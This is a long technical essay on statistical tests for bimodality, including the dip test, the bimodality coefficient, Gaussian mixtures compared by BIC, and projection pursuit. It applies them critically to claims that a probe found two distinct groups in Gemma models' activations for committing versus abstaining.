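A pulsar is a rotating neutron star that gradually slows down, and a glitch is a sudden small increase in its rotation speed. Anantharaman and Bhattacharya (2025), in *On Bactrian glitch-size distributions*, analysed the sizes of glitches in PSR J0537-6910, the pulsar with the most recorded glitches (53). A smoothed curve through the data appeared to have two humps. The dip test gave a dip of 0.053 and a p-value of 0.313, and they concluded from this that the distribution is "roughly 70 percent likely to be bimodal".

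The p-value doesn't support that conclusion. It means that 31.3% of samples of 53 values drawn from a uniform distribution would have a dip of 0.053 or more, so a dip of this size is quite ordinary for data with no second peak. Subtracting 0.313 from 1 gives the share of uniform samples with a smaller dip, not the probability that this pulsar has two peaks.

Calculating that probability requires knowing how common two-peaked distributions are among pulsars and how often they would produce such a p-value. Suppose that half of all pulsars have two-peaked distributions, and that a p-value between 0.30 and 0.33 occurs in 3% of the one-peaked cases and 2% of the two-peaked ones. A p-value of 0.313 would then lower the probability of two peaks from 50% to 2 / (2 + 3), or 40%. Anantharaman and Bhattacharya base their case for two peaks mainly on a comparison of fitted mixtures by BIC, which favoured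 two components. They also state incorrectly that the dip statistic ranges from zero to one; its maximum is 0.25.

A very small p-value is also easy to misread because it depends heavily on sample size. The typical dip for uniform samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so the p-value depends roughly on √*n* × *D*. Mächler's *Dip Test Distributions, P-values, and other Explorations* gives the example of quality ratings for 63 university statistics departments, which have a slightly larger dip than the pulsar's glitches.

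| Data | Number of values | Dip | √*n* × dip | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulsar glitches | 53 | 0.053 | 0.39 | 0.313 |
| Statistics departments | 63 | 0.060 | 0.47 | 0.087 |
| Gemma 3 projections | 2,000 | 0.051 | 2.3 | below 0.000001 |
| Gemma 4 projections | 2,000 | 0.13 | 5.8 | below 0.000001 |

The pulsar and Gemma 3 datasets have almost the same dip, but the pulsar's p-value is unremarkable while Gemma 3's is below one in a million, because the pulsar dataset has 53 values and Gemma 3's has 2,000. The p-value therefore measures how confidently one can rule out a single peak, and is a poor measure of how far apart the groups are. It also doesn't distinguish the two Gemma models, probably because both dips lie beyond the range of the table, which was built from about a million samples and can't show a p-value much below one in a million.

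A significant result is evidence of more than one peak, but there may be three or more. Greene and colleagues extended the test to check whether two peaks are enough. Their method cuts the sorted sample at a possible valley, computes the dip of each part, weights it by that part's share of the data, and keeps the larger weighted dip. It repeats this for every possible cut and takes the smallest of the resulting values. If that value is large, at least one part still has more than one peak wherever the sample is cut. For Gemma 4, this would directly test whether two groups are sufficient, but their tables stop at 400 values, so 2,000 trials would need new simulations.

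### Z-Dip

Di Martino and colleagues wanted a version of the dip that researchers could compare across samples of different sizes. Their Z-Dip is

*Z* = (*D* − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the dip in uniform samples of the same size. To estimate these, they simulated 20,000 uniform samples at each of 183 sample sizes, from 4 to 72,000. A *Z* near zero means that the dip is typical of a one-peaked distribution. A single threshold for *Z* replaces the separate critical values that the original test needs for each sample size, and on more than 88,000 distributions of opinions its decisions agreed almost perfectly with those of the original.

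When a distribution has several peaks, *Z* grows in proportion to √*N*, so despite its purpose, it does not measure how distinct two groups are. Di Martino and colleagues show that the dip approaches a fixed value as the sample grows, while σ keeps shrinking in proportion to 1/√*N*. If Kumaran had asked Gemma four times as many questions of the same kind, *Z* would have roughly doubled with no change in the model. The raw dip is therefore better for comparing the shapes of two large samples. For very large samples, Di Martino and colleagues propose correcting the score by computing it on smaller subsamples.

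They also argue that the original test increasingly rejects truly one-peaked distributions as samples grow, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. According to a result that Greene and colleagues use, √*n* × *D* tends to zero for distributions with a clear peak, such as the normal. The p-value depends on that product, so false alarms become rarer as the sample grows. Larger samples do make the test more likely to detect real but trivial second peaks. A separate group containing 3% of 2,000 trials could raise the dip to 0.015, giving √*n* × *D* = 0.67, well above the value for the statistics departments. A researcher might reasonably ignore such a group, but rejecting a single peak would still be correct.

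### Silverman's test

Silverman's test, from 1981, counts the peaks in a kernel density estimate, a smoothed version of the data made by placing a small normal curve on each value and adding the curves together. The bandwidth is the standard deviation of these curves. A narrow bandwidth gives many peaks, which merge as it widens. Skeptric's *Dip Statistic for Multimodality* (2020) calls choosing the right width "the trick".

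Silverman solved this by letting the data determine the bandwidth. For the values 0, 1, 9 and 10, the smoothed curve has four peaks at bandwidths below 0.5, two between 0.5 and about 4.5, and one above that. The critical bandwidth for one peak is the smallest that leaves only one, here about 4.5. A second peak that disappears only after a lot of smoothing is less likely to be due to chance.

To judge whether the critical bandwidth is unusually large, researchers draw many new samples from the one-peaked curve at that bandwidth. The p-value is the share of these samples that need a larger bandwidth to show only one peak. The same procedure can test two peaks against more than two, starting from the smallest bandwidth that leaves two.

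The main weakness of Silverman's test is that it applies one bandwidth to all the data. A few outliers form small bumps of their own, and smoothing these away may take a bandwidth so large that it also blurs the main part of the distribution. Outliers have little effect on the dip test, because a handful of values hardly changes the cumulative distribution. A projection with a long tail could therefore appear to have several peaks under Silverman's test but one under the dip test.

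### The bimodality coefficient

The bimodality coefficient doesn't look for peaks at all. It combines two summary numbers: the skewness γ, which measures how lopsided a distribution is, and the kurtosis κ, which measures how heavy its tails are and equals 3 for a normal distribution. The coefficient is

*BC* = (γ² + 1) / κ.

For a sample of *n* values with skewness *g* and excess kurtosis *k* (the kurtosis minus 3), both corrected for sample bias, the formula becomes

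*BC* = (*g*² + 1) / (*k* + 3(*n* − 1)² / ((*n* − 2)(*n* − 3))).

The coefficient lies between 0 and 1. Two well-separated groups leave few values in the tails, which lowers the kurtosis, and groups of unequal size also skew the distribution. Both effects raise the coefficient. A uniform distribution (γ = 0 and κ = 1.8) has a coefficient of 5/9, or about 0.556, and researchers usually take anything higher as a sign of two or more peaks.

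Skewness can raise the coefficient without any second peak. The exponential distribution, whose density falls steadily from its peak at zero, has γ = 2 and κ = 9, so its coefficient is also exactly 5/9. More strongly skewed distributions exceed the cut-off. The squares of values drawn from a standard normal distribution have one peak, at zero, but γ² = 8 and κ = 15, so the coefficient is 0.6. Di Martino, Cinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Polarization*, found the same failure in a simulation, where the coefficient indicated strong bimodality for 10,000 values from a steadily falling, one-peaked distribution.

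The coefficient can also be low when a distribution has two peaks. Two equal groups from normal distributions three standard deviations apart have two clear peaks, but the coefficient is only 0.49. It is about 0.46 for the weights and separation that Kumaran reports for Gemma 4, assuming equal widths.

These errors matter for activations because projections and predicted probabilities are often skewed. A model that is confident about most questions will have many predicted abstention probabilities near zero and a long tail of higher ones. The bimodality coefficient can exceed 5/9 for such data even if the tail contains no second group.

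## Comparing one-component and two-component mixtures

The second premise in the argument about Gemma is that two normal components describe the projections better than one. Comparing fitted models can reveal groups that the dip test misses because they merge into one peak. But unlike the dip test, this comparison assumes that each group follows a normal distribution.

### Fitting a mixture of two normal curves

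The density of a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is

*N*(*x*; μ, σ) = exp(−(*x* − μ)² / (2σ²)) / (σ√(2π)).

A Gaussian mixture is a weighted sum of such densities. With two components it is

*f*(*x*) = (1 − *p*) *N*(*x*; μ₁, σ₁) + *p* *N*(*x*; μ₂, σ₂),

where *p* is the mixture weight of the second component. The model has five parameters: two means, two standard deviations and one weight. A single normal distribution has two.

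The likelihood of a set of parameters is the product of the densities they give to the observed values. Fitting the model means finding the parameters with the highest likelihood. For a single normal distribution, these are the mean and standard deviation of the data. A mixture has no such formula because nobody knows which component each value came from, so researchers usually use expectation-maximisation (EM). EM starts from a guess and repeats two steps.

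1. For each value, use the current parameters to compute the probability that it came from the second component: *r*(*x*) = *p* *N*(*x*; μ₂, σ₂) / *f*(*x*).
2. Recompute the weights, means and standard deviations, counting each value towards the second component in proportion to *r* and towards the first in proportion to 1 − *r*.

The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, and the procedure stops when it barely changes.

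Suppose the data are 0, 1, 2 and 5, and the initial guess is two components with equal weights, means of 1 and 4, and standard deviations of 1. The first step gives the four values probabilities of 0.001, 0.011, 0.182 and 0.999 of belonging to the second component. These add up to 1.19, so the component's new weight is 1.19 / 4, or 0.30. Its new mean is

(0.001 × 0 + 0.011 × 1 + 0.182 × 2 + 0.999 × 5) / 1.19 ≈ 4.50.

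| | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.50 → 0.70 | 0.50 → 0.30 |
| Mean | 1 → 0.94 | 4 → 4.50 |
| Standard deviation | 1 → 0.80 | 1 → 1.13 |

If the rounds continue, the second component closes in on the single value 5 and its standard deviation shrinks towards zero. The density at 5 then grows without limit, and so does the likelihood. Every Gaussian mixture with separate standard deviations has this flaw, so the highest likelihood is not a usable target unless something prevents the collapse. Vollmer, Holzmann and Schwaiger (2012), in *Peaks vs. Components*, prevent it by adding a penalty to the log-likelihood. For each component, the penalty is

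−(*s*²/σ² + ln(σ²/*s*²)) / 20,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the whole sample. It is slight for ordinary values of σ but overwhelming when σ is close to zero.

EM can also stop at a local maximum, where no small change improves the fit but a very different set of parameters would. In *Types of Likelihood Maxima in Mixture Models*, Seidel and Ševčíková (2004) found that different starting strategies led to different types of maxima in mixtures of two exponential distributions. The usual precaution is to run EM from many starting points and keep the best result. Kumaran used the EM routine in scikit-learn, a Python library, but does not report the number of starting points.

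### What a BIC difference of 348 means

A mixture of two normal curves always fits at least as well as one, since it can imitate a single curve by making its components identical. A fair comparison must therefore charge for the extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion does this with the formula

BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*,

where *k* is the number of parameters, *n* the number of values and *L* the highest likelihood that the fit reached. Lower is better, although some papers reverse the sign.

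For the 2,000 trials of Gemma 4, the penalty is 2 ln 2,000 for one component and 5 ln 2,000 for two, a difference of 3 × 7.60, or about 22.8. Kumaran reports that two components did better by 348 points after this penalty, so twice the gain in log-likelihood is 348 + 22.8 = 370.8. The gain is 185.4, or about 0.093 nats (natural-log units of information) per trial, so the two-component density at a typical observed value is about 10% higher than the single normal density.

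An improvement of only 10% per trial adds up over 2,000 trials to overwhelming evidence that one normal curve is the wrong description. With 8,000 trials and the same average gain, the BIC difference would be about 1,456. With fewer than about 70 trials, the total gain would be smaller than the penalty, and BIC would favour one component. Like the p-value of the dip test, the BIC difference therefore depends heavily on sample size and is a poor measure of how distinct two groups are.

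We can estimate the missing BIC difference for Gemma 3 from its other figures. If its two components were normal with equal standard deviations and had the reported weights and separation, the average gain would be only about 0.019 nat per trial. That gives a BIC difference of about 50 in favour of two components, which would be strong evidence by the usual standards but is much smaller than the difference for Gemma 4.

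Kumaran compared only one component with two. The dip reported for Gemma 4 is too large for two single-peaked groups of the reported sizes, so a fit with three or more components would have been informative. If that fit had a lower BIC than the fit with two, the match between two components and two behaviours would be much weaker evidence.

### Why the ordinary likelihood-ratio test fails

Statisticians often compare a simple model with a more complex one using the likelihood-ratio statistic, which is twice the gain in log-likelihood. In many settings, if the simple model is true, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for each extra parameter. The two-component mixture has three extra parameters, so the 5% cut-off would be 7.8.

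The chi-squared approximation requires the simple model to correspond to one point inside the range of the complex model's parameters. A single normal distribution, treated as a special case of a two-component mixture, doesn't meet this requirement. Setting *p* to 0 gives a single normal distribution, but 0 is on the boundary of the allowed range because a weight can't be negative. The second component can then have any mean μ₂ and standard deviation σ₂ without changing the density. Making the two components identical also gives a single normal distribution, and the weight can then take any value.

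As a result, the fitting procedure can try many positions for the second component and place it wherever a few values happen to cluster. Even if the data come from one normal distribution, the best of these chance improvements tends to be larger than the chi-squared distribution predicts, so using 7.8 as the cutoff would produce too many false positives.

The parametric bootstrap replaces the chi-squared distribution with a simulated one. Geoffrey McLachlan proposed it for normal mixtures in 1987, in *On Bootstrapping the Likelihood Ratio Test Statistic for the Number of Components in a Normal Mixture*.

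1. Fit one component and two components to the data, and compute the likelihood-ratio statistic.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the fitted single normal distribution.
3. Fit both models to the new sample, and compute its statistic.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of simulated statistics that are at least as large as the observed one.

The fits in steps 1 and 3 need the same starting strategy. A more thorough search on the observed data than on the simulated samples would make the observed statistic look too large. The choice of strategy also affects how often the test detects a real mixture, as Seidel and Ševčíková found for exponential distributions.

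The same procedure can test two components against three, by simulating from the fitted two-component mixture. Vollmer and colleagues used it to count groups of countries by income, with 1,000 simulated samples per test. They analysed the logarithm of income per person in 151 countries for every year from 1970 to 2009. The test rejected a single normal distribution in every year. From 1973 to 1995, it also rejected two components in favour of more, but it did not do so from 1996 onwards, by which time the poor and middle groups had merged into one.

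For Gemma 4, the bootstrap would also reject a single normal distribution, because the observed statistic is 370.8 and samples of 2,000 values from a normal distribution would produce nothing close to it. The bootstrap is more useful for small samples and for testing a third component. It also shares BIC's main weakness of comparing two groups only with a single normal distribution.

### How one skewed group can look like two

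BIC compares two normal curves with one. If the data form a single group with a long tail on one side, one normal curve fits badly, and a second improves the fit by covering the tail. Clifton, Braun and Abrams (2018) give this warning in *Handicap principle implies emergence of dimorphic ornaments*, where they use BIC to look for distinct large and small forms of antlers, horns and other animal ornaments.

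A lognormal distribution shows how large the effect can be. Draw *z* from a standard normal distribution and compute *x* = exp(0.4*z*). The density of *x* has one peak, at about 0.85, and a longer tail on the right. The best single normal curve has a mean of 1.08 and a standard deviation of 0.45. Now consider a mixture with these components:

- weight 75%, mean 0.93, standard deviation 0.29
- weight 25%, mean 1.55, standard deviation 0.52.

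Numerical integration shows that this mixture's average log density is about 0.096 nat higher than the single normal curve's. With 2,000 values, BIC would therefore favour two components by at least 360 points on average, which is more than the difference in Gemma 4. The data nevertheless come from one group with one peak, and their logarithms are exactly normally distributed.

Heavy tails have a similar effect even when a distribution is symmetrical. The Laplace distribution, for example, has a sharp central peak and tails that fall more slowly than a normal curve's. A two-component mixture can approximate it with a narrow and a wide component centred at the same point. With 2,000 values from a Laplace distribution, BIC would favour two components by at least 235 points on average.

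| Data | BIC difference at 2,000 values | Separation of the components |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, one group | at least 360 | 1.5 |
| Laplace, one group | at least 235 | 0 |
| Gemma 4, as reported | 348 | 3.06 |

The last column gives the distance between the component means, in pooled standard deviations, for the mixtures used in these calculations. Gemma 4's BIC difference of 348 could easily come from one skewed group, but its separation of 3.06 is much larger than this degree of skew or symmetrical heavy tails would produce. The separation is therefore better evidence against a single smooth group than the BIC difference is.

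The same problem occurs with real measurements. Clifton and colleagues collected the durations of 80 fights between fiddler crabs. Most fights were short and a few were very long. The best model by BIC had four normal components for the raw durations, but only one for their logarithms. The dip test gave no evidence of a second peak on either scale (p = 0.71 and 0.64).

Taking logarithms doesn't always help, because it can also create a component. For the darkness of the manes of lions over five years old, BIC favoured one component on the original scale and two on the logarithmic scale. Clifton and colleagues considered 23 datasets good enough to analyse. A mixture of normal curves fitted better than a single normal curve in 13 of them, but tests for peaks rejected a single peak in only seven of the 23. Where a mixture fitted better but a single peak wasn't rejected, some datasets may contain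 groups that overlap too much to form separate peaks, or too few animals for a test to detect them. Others may contain a single group that isn't normally distributed.

Vollmer and colleagues prefer components to peaks because the number of peaks can depend on the scale. A smoothed curve through the 1985 incomes had two peaks in dollars and three after a logarithmic transformation, which makes it hard to treat peaks as real groups of countries. They argue that the number of components stays the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the values. But this holds only if the shapes of the components change with the scale. For example, a mixture of two normal curves in log income is a mixture of two lognormal curves in dollars. If a researcher fits normal curves on both scales, as with the crab fights, the number of components can change.

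A probe's output can be a projection or a predicted probability. Converting the projection to a probability with the logistic function can change both the number of peaks and the number of normal components that BIC selects. A finding of two components should hold on more than one reasonable scale before anyone treats it as a property of the network.

### Fairer rivals and held-out data

The most direct remedy is to compare the mixture of two normal distributions with single distributions that can be skewed or have heavy tails. The skew-normal distribution adds a parameter for skewness to the normal distribution, Student's *t* adds one for the weight of the tails, and the skew-*t* has both. If one of these single distributions has a lower BIC than the two-normal mixture, the comparison no longer supports two groups.

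In the lognormal example, a single lognormal distribution fits better than the mixture described above by about 0.025 nat per value, and it has two parameters instead of five. With 2,000 values, its BIC is lower by about 120 points on average. Including the lognormal among the candidates therefore reverses the earlier result, which seemed to show two groups clearly.

The same skewed distributions can also be used as mixture components. If a mixture of two skewed distributions fits better than one, that would be stronger evidence for two groups than Kumaran's comparison. Skewed components would be useful even if nobody doubted that there were two groups. When the groups are skewed, a normal component fitted to one group may include part of the other group's tail, so its estimated weight, mean and standard deviation can all be wrong.

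Held-out likelihood is another useful check. A researcher computes each model's average log density on trials it was not fitted to, using the same five-fold cross-validation as for the probes. The method needs no penalty term, because extra parameters that only fit noise in the training data do not help on new trials. It also works for models whose parameters are hard to count. For Gemma 4, the result could be compared directly with the 0.093 nat per trial implied by BIC.

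Held-out likelihood guards against fitting noise, but it doesn't guard against mistaking a skewed or heavy-tailed distribution for two groups. Two normal curves predict new values from a lognormal distribution better than one normal curve does, because the new values have the same long tail as the values used for fitting. A careful analysis therefore also needs to compare the two-component mixture with single skewed and heavy-tailed distributions.

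Testing for peaks does not require assuming a shape. For small samples, Clifton and colleagues propose a version of the dip test that compares the data with a similar one-peaked distribution rather than the uniform distribution. They draw the comparison samples from the smoothed curve used in Silverman's test. For the antler lengths of 242 roe deer, the original dip test gave a p-value of 0.034 and the new version gave 0.0012. In simulations from their own model of ornament evolution, the new version also detected two peaks in smaller samples than the original test could.

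### When two components make one peak

Even when two normal components describe the data correctly, their sum may have a single peak. If the components have equal standard deviations, an exact rule determines whether it does. Robertson and Fryer derived conditions for peaks in normal mixtures in 1969, and Holzmann and Vollmer later based a statistical test on them.

Choose the scale so that both standard deviations are 1, and place the larger component at 0 and the smaller one, with weight *p*, at *d*. A peak or valley can occur only where the slope of the density is zero. This happens where the downward slope of the larger component equals the upward slope of the smaller one. Writing out both slopes and taking logarithms gives

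ln(*x* / (*d* − *x*)) − *dx* + *d*²/2 = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The right side is a constant. The left side has slope *d* / (*x*(*d* − *x*)) − *d*, which is positive wherever *x*(*d* − *x*) is less than 1. The largest value of *x*(*d* − *x*) is *d*²/4. If *d* is at most 2, the left side therefore increases as *x* goes from 0 to *d* and equals the constant exactly once, so the mixture has one peak whatever the weights.

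If *d* is greater than 2, the left side rises, falls and rises again. It can then equal the constant three times, at two peaks and the valley between them. This happens only if

|ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))| < ½ *d* √(*d*² − 4) − 2 ln((*d* + √(*d*² − 4)) / 2).

As the weights become more unequal, the left side of this inequality grows, so the components must be further apart for the smaller one to have its own peak. The table shows the minimum weight the smaller component needs for this.

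| Separation, in standard deviations | Smallest share that produces a second peak |
|---|---|
| 2 or less | none |
| 2.19 (Gemma 3) | 47.2% |
| 2.5 | 38.0% |
| 3 | 19.3% |
| 3.06 (Gemma 4) | 17.3% |
| 3.5 | 6.2% |
| 4 | 1.3% |

If the two components fitted to Gemma 3 have equal standard deviations, the fitted density clearly has one peak. The reported separation between the means is 2.19 standard deviations, and at that separation the smaller component would need a weight of at least 47.2% to produce two peaks. Its weight is 32.8%, which would require a separation of about 2.64 standard deviations.

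Gemma 4 comes much closer to having a second peak. Its smaller component has a weight of 15.7%, and a second peak would require either a weight of 17.3% or a separation of 3.11 standard deviations instead of 3.06. With equal standard deviations, the fitted density has one peak and a nearly flat shoulder, which falls by only about 3% between 2.5 and 3 standard deviations above the centre of the larger component. The smaller component contains about 314 trials, so the standard error of its mean alone is at least 0.056 standard deviations. The fit therefore can't reliably distinguish a shoulder from a very slight second peak.

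Kumaran calls the Gemma 4 projection "strongly bimodal" and refers to the two fitted components as modes. By this calculation, the mixture fit supports that description only if the components have unequal spreads. The mixture fit and the dip test therefore do not confirm the same thing.

Researchers can check how many peaks a fitted mixture has with the R package *bimodalitytest* (Schwaiger, Holzmann and Vollmer, 2013). One function reports whether a mixture of two normal curves has one peak or two, even if their standard deviations differ. Another tests whether the data support two peaks, assuming two normal components. This test would suit Gemma 4, where the question is whether the second component is distinct enough to have its own peak.

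The separation and weights can also be used to estimate how many trials lie between the components. Vollmer and colleagues used the probability *r*(*x*) from the first step of EM to assign countries to income groups and to see which assignments were uncertain. Again assuming equal standard deviations, about 13% of trials for Gemma 4 and about 40% for Gemma 3 would have a probability between 10% and 90% of belonging to the smaller component. "Near-categorical" is thus a reasonable description of the fitted components in Gemma 4, although some trials lie between them, but it would be a poor description of those in Gemma 3.

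### What unequal spreads would change

A narrow component has a taller peak than a wide one with the same weight. If the smaller component is narrower than the larger one, it may therefore produce a second peak at a separation where equal components would merge. If the smaller component is wider, its peak is lower and disappears more easily.

The reported separation does not show which case applies, because its denominator averages the two components' standard deviations, and many pairs of values give the same average. For Gemma 3, the means differ by 3.98 and the separation is 2.19, so the pooled standard deviation is 3.98 / 2.19, or about 1.82, but the two individual values could be very different. Kumaran's methods section lists each component's standard deviation among the quantities to be reported, but the results omit them for both models.

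At the reported separation and weights, the mixture for Gemma 3 would have two clear peaks if the smaller component were half as wide as the larger one. Unequal spreads could therefore explain why the dip test rejected a single peak for Gemma 3. For Gemma 4, the smaller component would have its own peak if its standard deviation were less than about 0.7 times the larger one's.

The BIC difference for Gemma 4 is a further clue because it depends on the spreads as well as the separation. The table shows the average BIC difference that 2,000 trials would produce if the data came from two normal components with the reported weights and separation.

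| Standard deviation of the smaller component, relative to the larger | Expected BIC difference | Peaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | about 350 | 1 |
| 1 | about 280 | 1 |
| 0.5 | about 130 | 2 |
| 0.23 | about 320 | 2 |

Chance would typically move these figures by about 30 points in either direction, so the reported difference of 348 fits two quite different mixtures. In the first, the two components have nearly equal spreads, with the abstention component perhaps slightly wider, and the density has a single peak with a shoulder. In the second, the abstention component is very narrow, about a fifth as wide as the commitment component, and the density has two distinct peaks. An abstention component about half as wide as the commitment component fits the reported difference poorly.

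Even the narrow cluster would not explain the reported dip of 0.13, because a group of this size can produce a dip of at most 0.079, however narrow it is. The two missing standard deviations would show which interpretation the fitted mixture supports. Judging whether normal components are suitable would still require comparing them with skewed and heavy-tailed alternatives.

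## How the choice of direction can create two groups

Researchers can apply the dip test and the comparison of mixtures to any list of numbers, however they obtained it. Kumaran obtained the numbers for Gemma by projecting activations onto a direction that a probe had learned from the commit and abstain labels. A probe is trained to separate the two kinds of trial, and the direction it learns may separate only the trials used in training. Premise 5 of the argument about Gemma, that the gap between the groups is a feature of the activations, would then be false.

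### Separating any labelling

Suppose we record three trials from a toy network whose activation on each trial is three numbers. The network commits on the first two trials and abstains on the third. We want a direction *w* that gives both commit trials a projection of 1 and the abstain trial −1. This gives three equations in three unknowns, and the solution is *w* = (−1, 0, 1).

If the model had abstained on the second trial instead, a different direction would separate the trials just as perfectly.

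| Activation | Projection onto (−1, 0, 1) | Projection onto (5/3, −2/3, −1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | −1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1), a new trial | 0 | 0.67 |

The new trial, which played no part in choosing either direction, doesn't land on 1 or −1 in either column.

With *n* trials and *p* numbers in each activation, finding a direction that reproduces the labels means solving *n* equations in *p* unknowns. If *p* is at least *n* and no activation is a weighted sum of the others, a solution exists for every possible labelling, including a random one. In that case, perfect separation of the training trials is not evidence that the activations contain information about the labels.

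Kumaran had 2,000 trials and trained each cross-validated probe on 1,600 of them. The four base models in Tsatsos's study have activations of 3,584 to 5,120 numbers. Models as large as the two Gemmas very probably have activations of at least 2,000 numbers, which is more than the number of training trials, so their probes could probably have separated any labelling of those trials.

### Data piling

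*The maximal data piling direction for discrimination* (Ahn and Marron, 2010) studies data piling, in which the projections onto a direction take only two values, one for each class. Many such directions exist when the data have enough dimensions, and the maximal data piling direction is the one that puts the two piles furthest apart. According to *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017), data piling becomes possible once the number of dimensions reaches one less than the number of data points. With fewer dimensions, the formula for the maximal direction gives the same result as Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method for separating two classes, and the projections within each class stay spread out.

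Projections that pile up at two points would pass every test for two groups. If the piles were split in the same proportions as Gemma 3's commit and abstain trials, the dip statistic would be 0.16, three times the reported value. The fitted components would have almost no width, so their separation in pooled standard deviations would be very large.

Kim, Ahn and Jung (2022), in *Double Data Piling for Heterogeneous Covariance Models*, explain that training data from any source can pile along a direction, but new data from the same source generally don't pile along it. They also worked out when new data do pile, in the limit where the number of dimensions grows and the number of trials stays fixed. Their theory assumes that the class means differ in nearly all dimensions. If the variation within each class is also spread over many dimensions, new trials pile along the maximal direction. If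 a few directions carry a large share of that variation, new trials spread out along parallel lines or planes, and they pile only along a direction at right angles to these. In their model, then, piling of new trials reflects a real difference between the classes.

Kumaran's probes used logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, so they would not have sent each class to a single point, as a maximal piling direction does. But with thousands of inputs, many tiny weights can add up to a large score, so such a probe would usually still leave a clear gap between the two classes in its training data.

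### Directions that give noise a shape

Choosing a direction can produce shapes other than two groups. In *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018) studied which shapes projections can take when the direction is chosen after seeing the data. Their data had no structure, and every number was an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The possible shapes depend on *p*/*n*, the ratio of dimensions to data points.

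| Ratio of dimensions to trials | Shapes that some direction can produce |
|---|---|
| grows without limit | any distribution |
| settles above 1 | any shape with finite variance, if it is narrow enough |
| settles between 0 and 1 | some non-normal shapes, such as a normal distribution mixed with a smaller share of another |
| shrinks to 0 | only the normal distribution |

Bickel and colleagues conclude that a search for interesting directions may find "an apparent structure that has no statistical significance". The exception is a search limited to directions that use only a few of the dimensions, because the projections then always approach a normal distribution.

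Zhang, Ye and Wang (2023), in *A Computational Perspective on Projection Pursuit in High Dimensions*, turned these results into simulations. When *p* is at least *n*, they start from the formula

*z* = *X* (*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹ *a*,

where *X* has one column for each trial and *a* lists the projections that one would like to see. Multiplying both sides by *X*ᵀ gives *X*ᵀ*z* = *a*, so the trials land exactly where requested. They applied this to 100 trials of 1,000 noise values each, and asked for two normal curves centred at −2 and 2 with standard deviations of 0.5. The resulting projections had the two requested peaks. A direction drawn at random, without looking at the data, gave a single peak.

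The formula can also be applied to numbers closer to Gemma's. If 2,000 trials each contain 5,000 noise values, and half the trials are randomly labeled "commit" and the rest "abstain", a direction of length one can put the commit trials at about −1.22 and the abstain trials at about 1.22. New noise trials projected onto the same direction form a single bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Another direction could give the original 2,000 trials the shape reported for Gemma 4, with components of 84.3% and 15.7% that are 3.06 standard deviations apart.

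Adding trials reduces this problem only slowly. Zhang and colleagues also simulated 626 trials with 500 dimensions, and could still make about a third of the trials form a two-peaked shape. Montanari and Zhou (2022), in *Overparametrized linear dimensionality reductions*, proved that when the number of trials *n* and the number of dimensions *p* are both large, projections of noise can differ from a standard normal distribution by at most √(*p*/*n*). They measured the difference as the root-mean-square distance the values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For 5,000 dimensions and 2,000 trials, the limit is 1.58. Lowering it to 0.1 would take 500,000 trials. They also proved that exact piling of noise is impossible when trials outnumber dimensions, which agrees with the threshold for data piling.

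Few directions show two peaks when the data are projected onto them. Montanari and Zhou recount a result by Diaconis and Freedman that, under mild conditions, most projections of high-dimensional data look nearly normal, even when the data have real structure. A genuine two-state signal could be invisible along almost every direction, so researchers have to search for a direction that reveals it, and that search makes false positives possible.

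Unlike independent noise, real activations have correlated entries, and a few directions often account for much of their variation. This leaves less freedom in choosing a direction than the number of dimensions implies. These calculations show what a trained direction could do, but they give little indication of how much of Gemma's gap arose this way.

### Checking Gemma's separation against its AUROC

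Kumaran computed the AUROC of 0.94 for Gemma 4 from held-out trials, so overfitting did not inflate it. This allows a rough check on the reported separation of 3.06. If the projections used to calculate the separation were also held out, it should be consistent with the AUROC.

Suppose that commit scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and abstain scores one with mean μ₂ and standard deviation σ₂. Subtract the score of a random commit trial from that of a random abstain trial. The difference is normal, with mean μ₂ − μ₁ and variance σ₁² + σ₂². AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

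AUROC = Φ( (μ₂ − μ₁) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) ) = Φ( *d* / √2 ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and *d* is the separation in pooled standard deviations. The formula doesn't require equal spreads, because the paper's pooled standard deviation averages the two variances in just the way the formula needs.

| | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported separation | 3.06 | 2.19 |
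| AUROC implied by that separation | 0.985 | 0.939 |
| Reported held-out AUROC | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Separation implied by that AUROC | 2.2 | 2.3 |

For Gemma 3 the figures roughly agree. The small difference may arise because the separation is calculated from the fitted components, while the AUROC is calculated from the actual commit and abstain trials. On the projection axis, the trial means are 4.56 apart and the component means are 3.98 apart. Using the larger distance with the same pooled standard deviation gives an AUROC of 0.96, so the reported 0.95 lies between the two predictions.

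For Gemma 4 they disagree by 0.045, which is unlikely to be due to chance because the standard error of an AUROC of 0.94, with 306 abstain trials and 1,694 commit trials, is about 0.01. If the held-out separation is really about 2.2, Gemma 4 is much like Gemma 3, and "near-categorical" is too strong a description.

One possible cause of the two groups is that Kumaran projected trials that were also used to train the direction. Kumaran reports using held-out predictions for the analysis of variance, but doesn't say whether the projections also used held-out trials.

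Other results in the paper count against this explanation. If the direction had been trained on the projected trials, Gemma 3's separation should also be inflated, and it isn't. The correctness probe provides stronger evidence. Kumaran projected the same trials onto that probe's direction and reports only weak separation between right and wrong answers. An overfitted probe would have separated them clearly in its own training data.

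The reported means are evidence against another possibility, that the fitted components and the behaviours don't quite match. If about 24 abstain trials belonged to the commit component, and about 24 commit trials to the abstain component, the AUROC would fall from 0.985 to 0.94. The mean of the abstain trials would also move about 0.24 standard deviations away from the mean of the abstain component, and the paper reports a difference of no more than 0.02.

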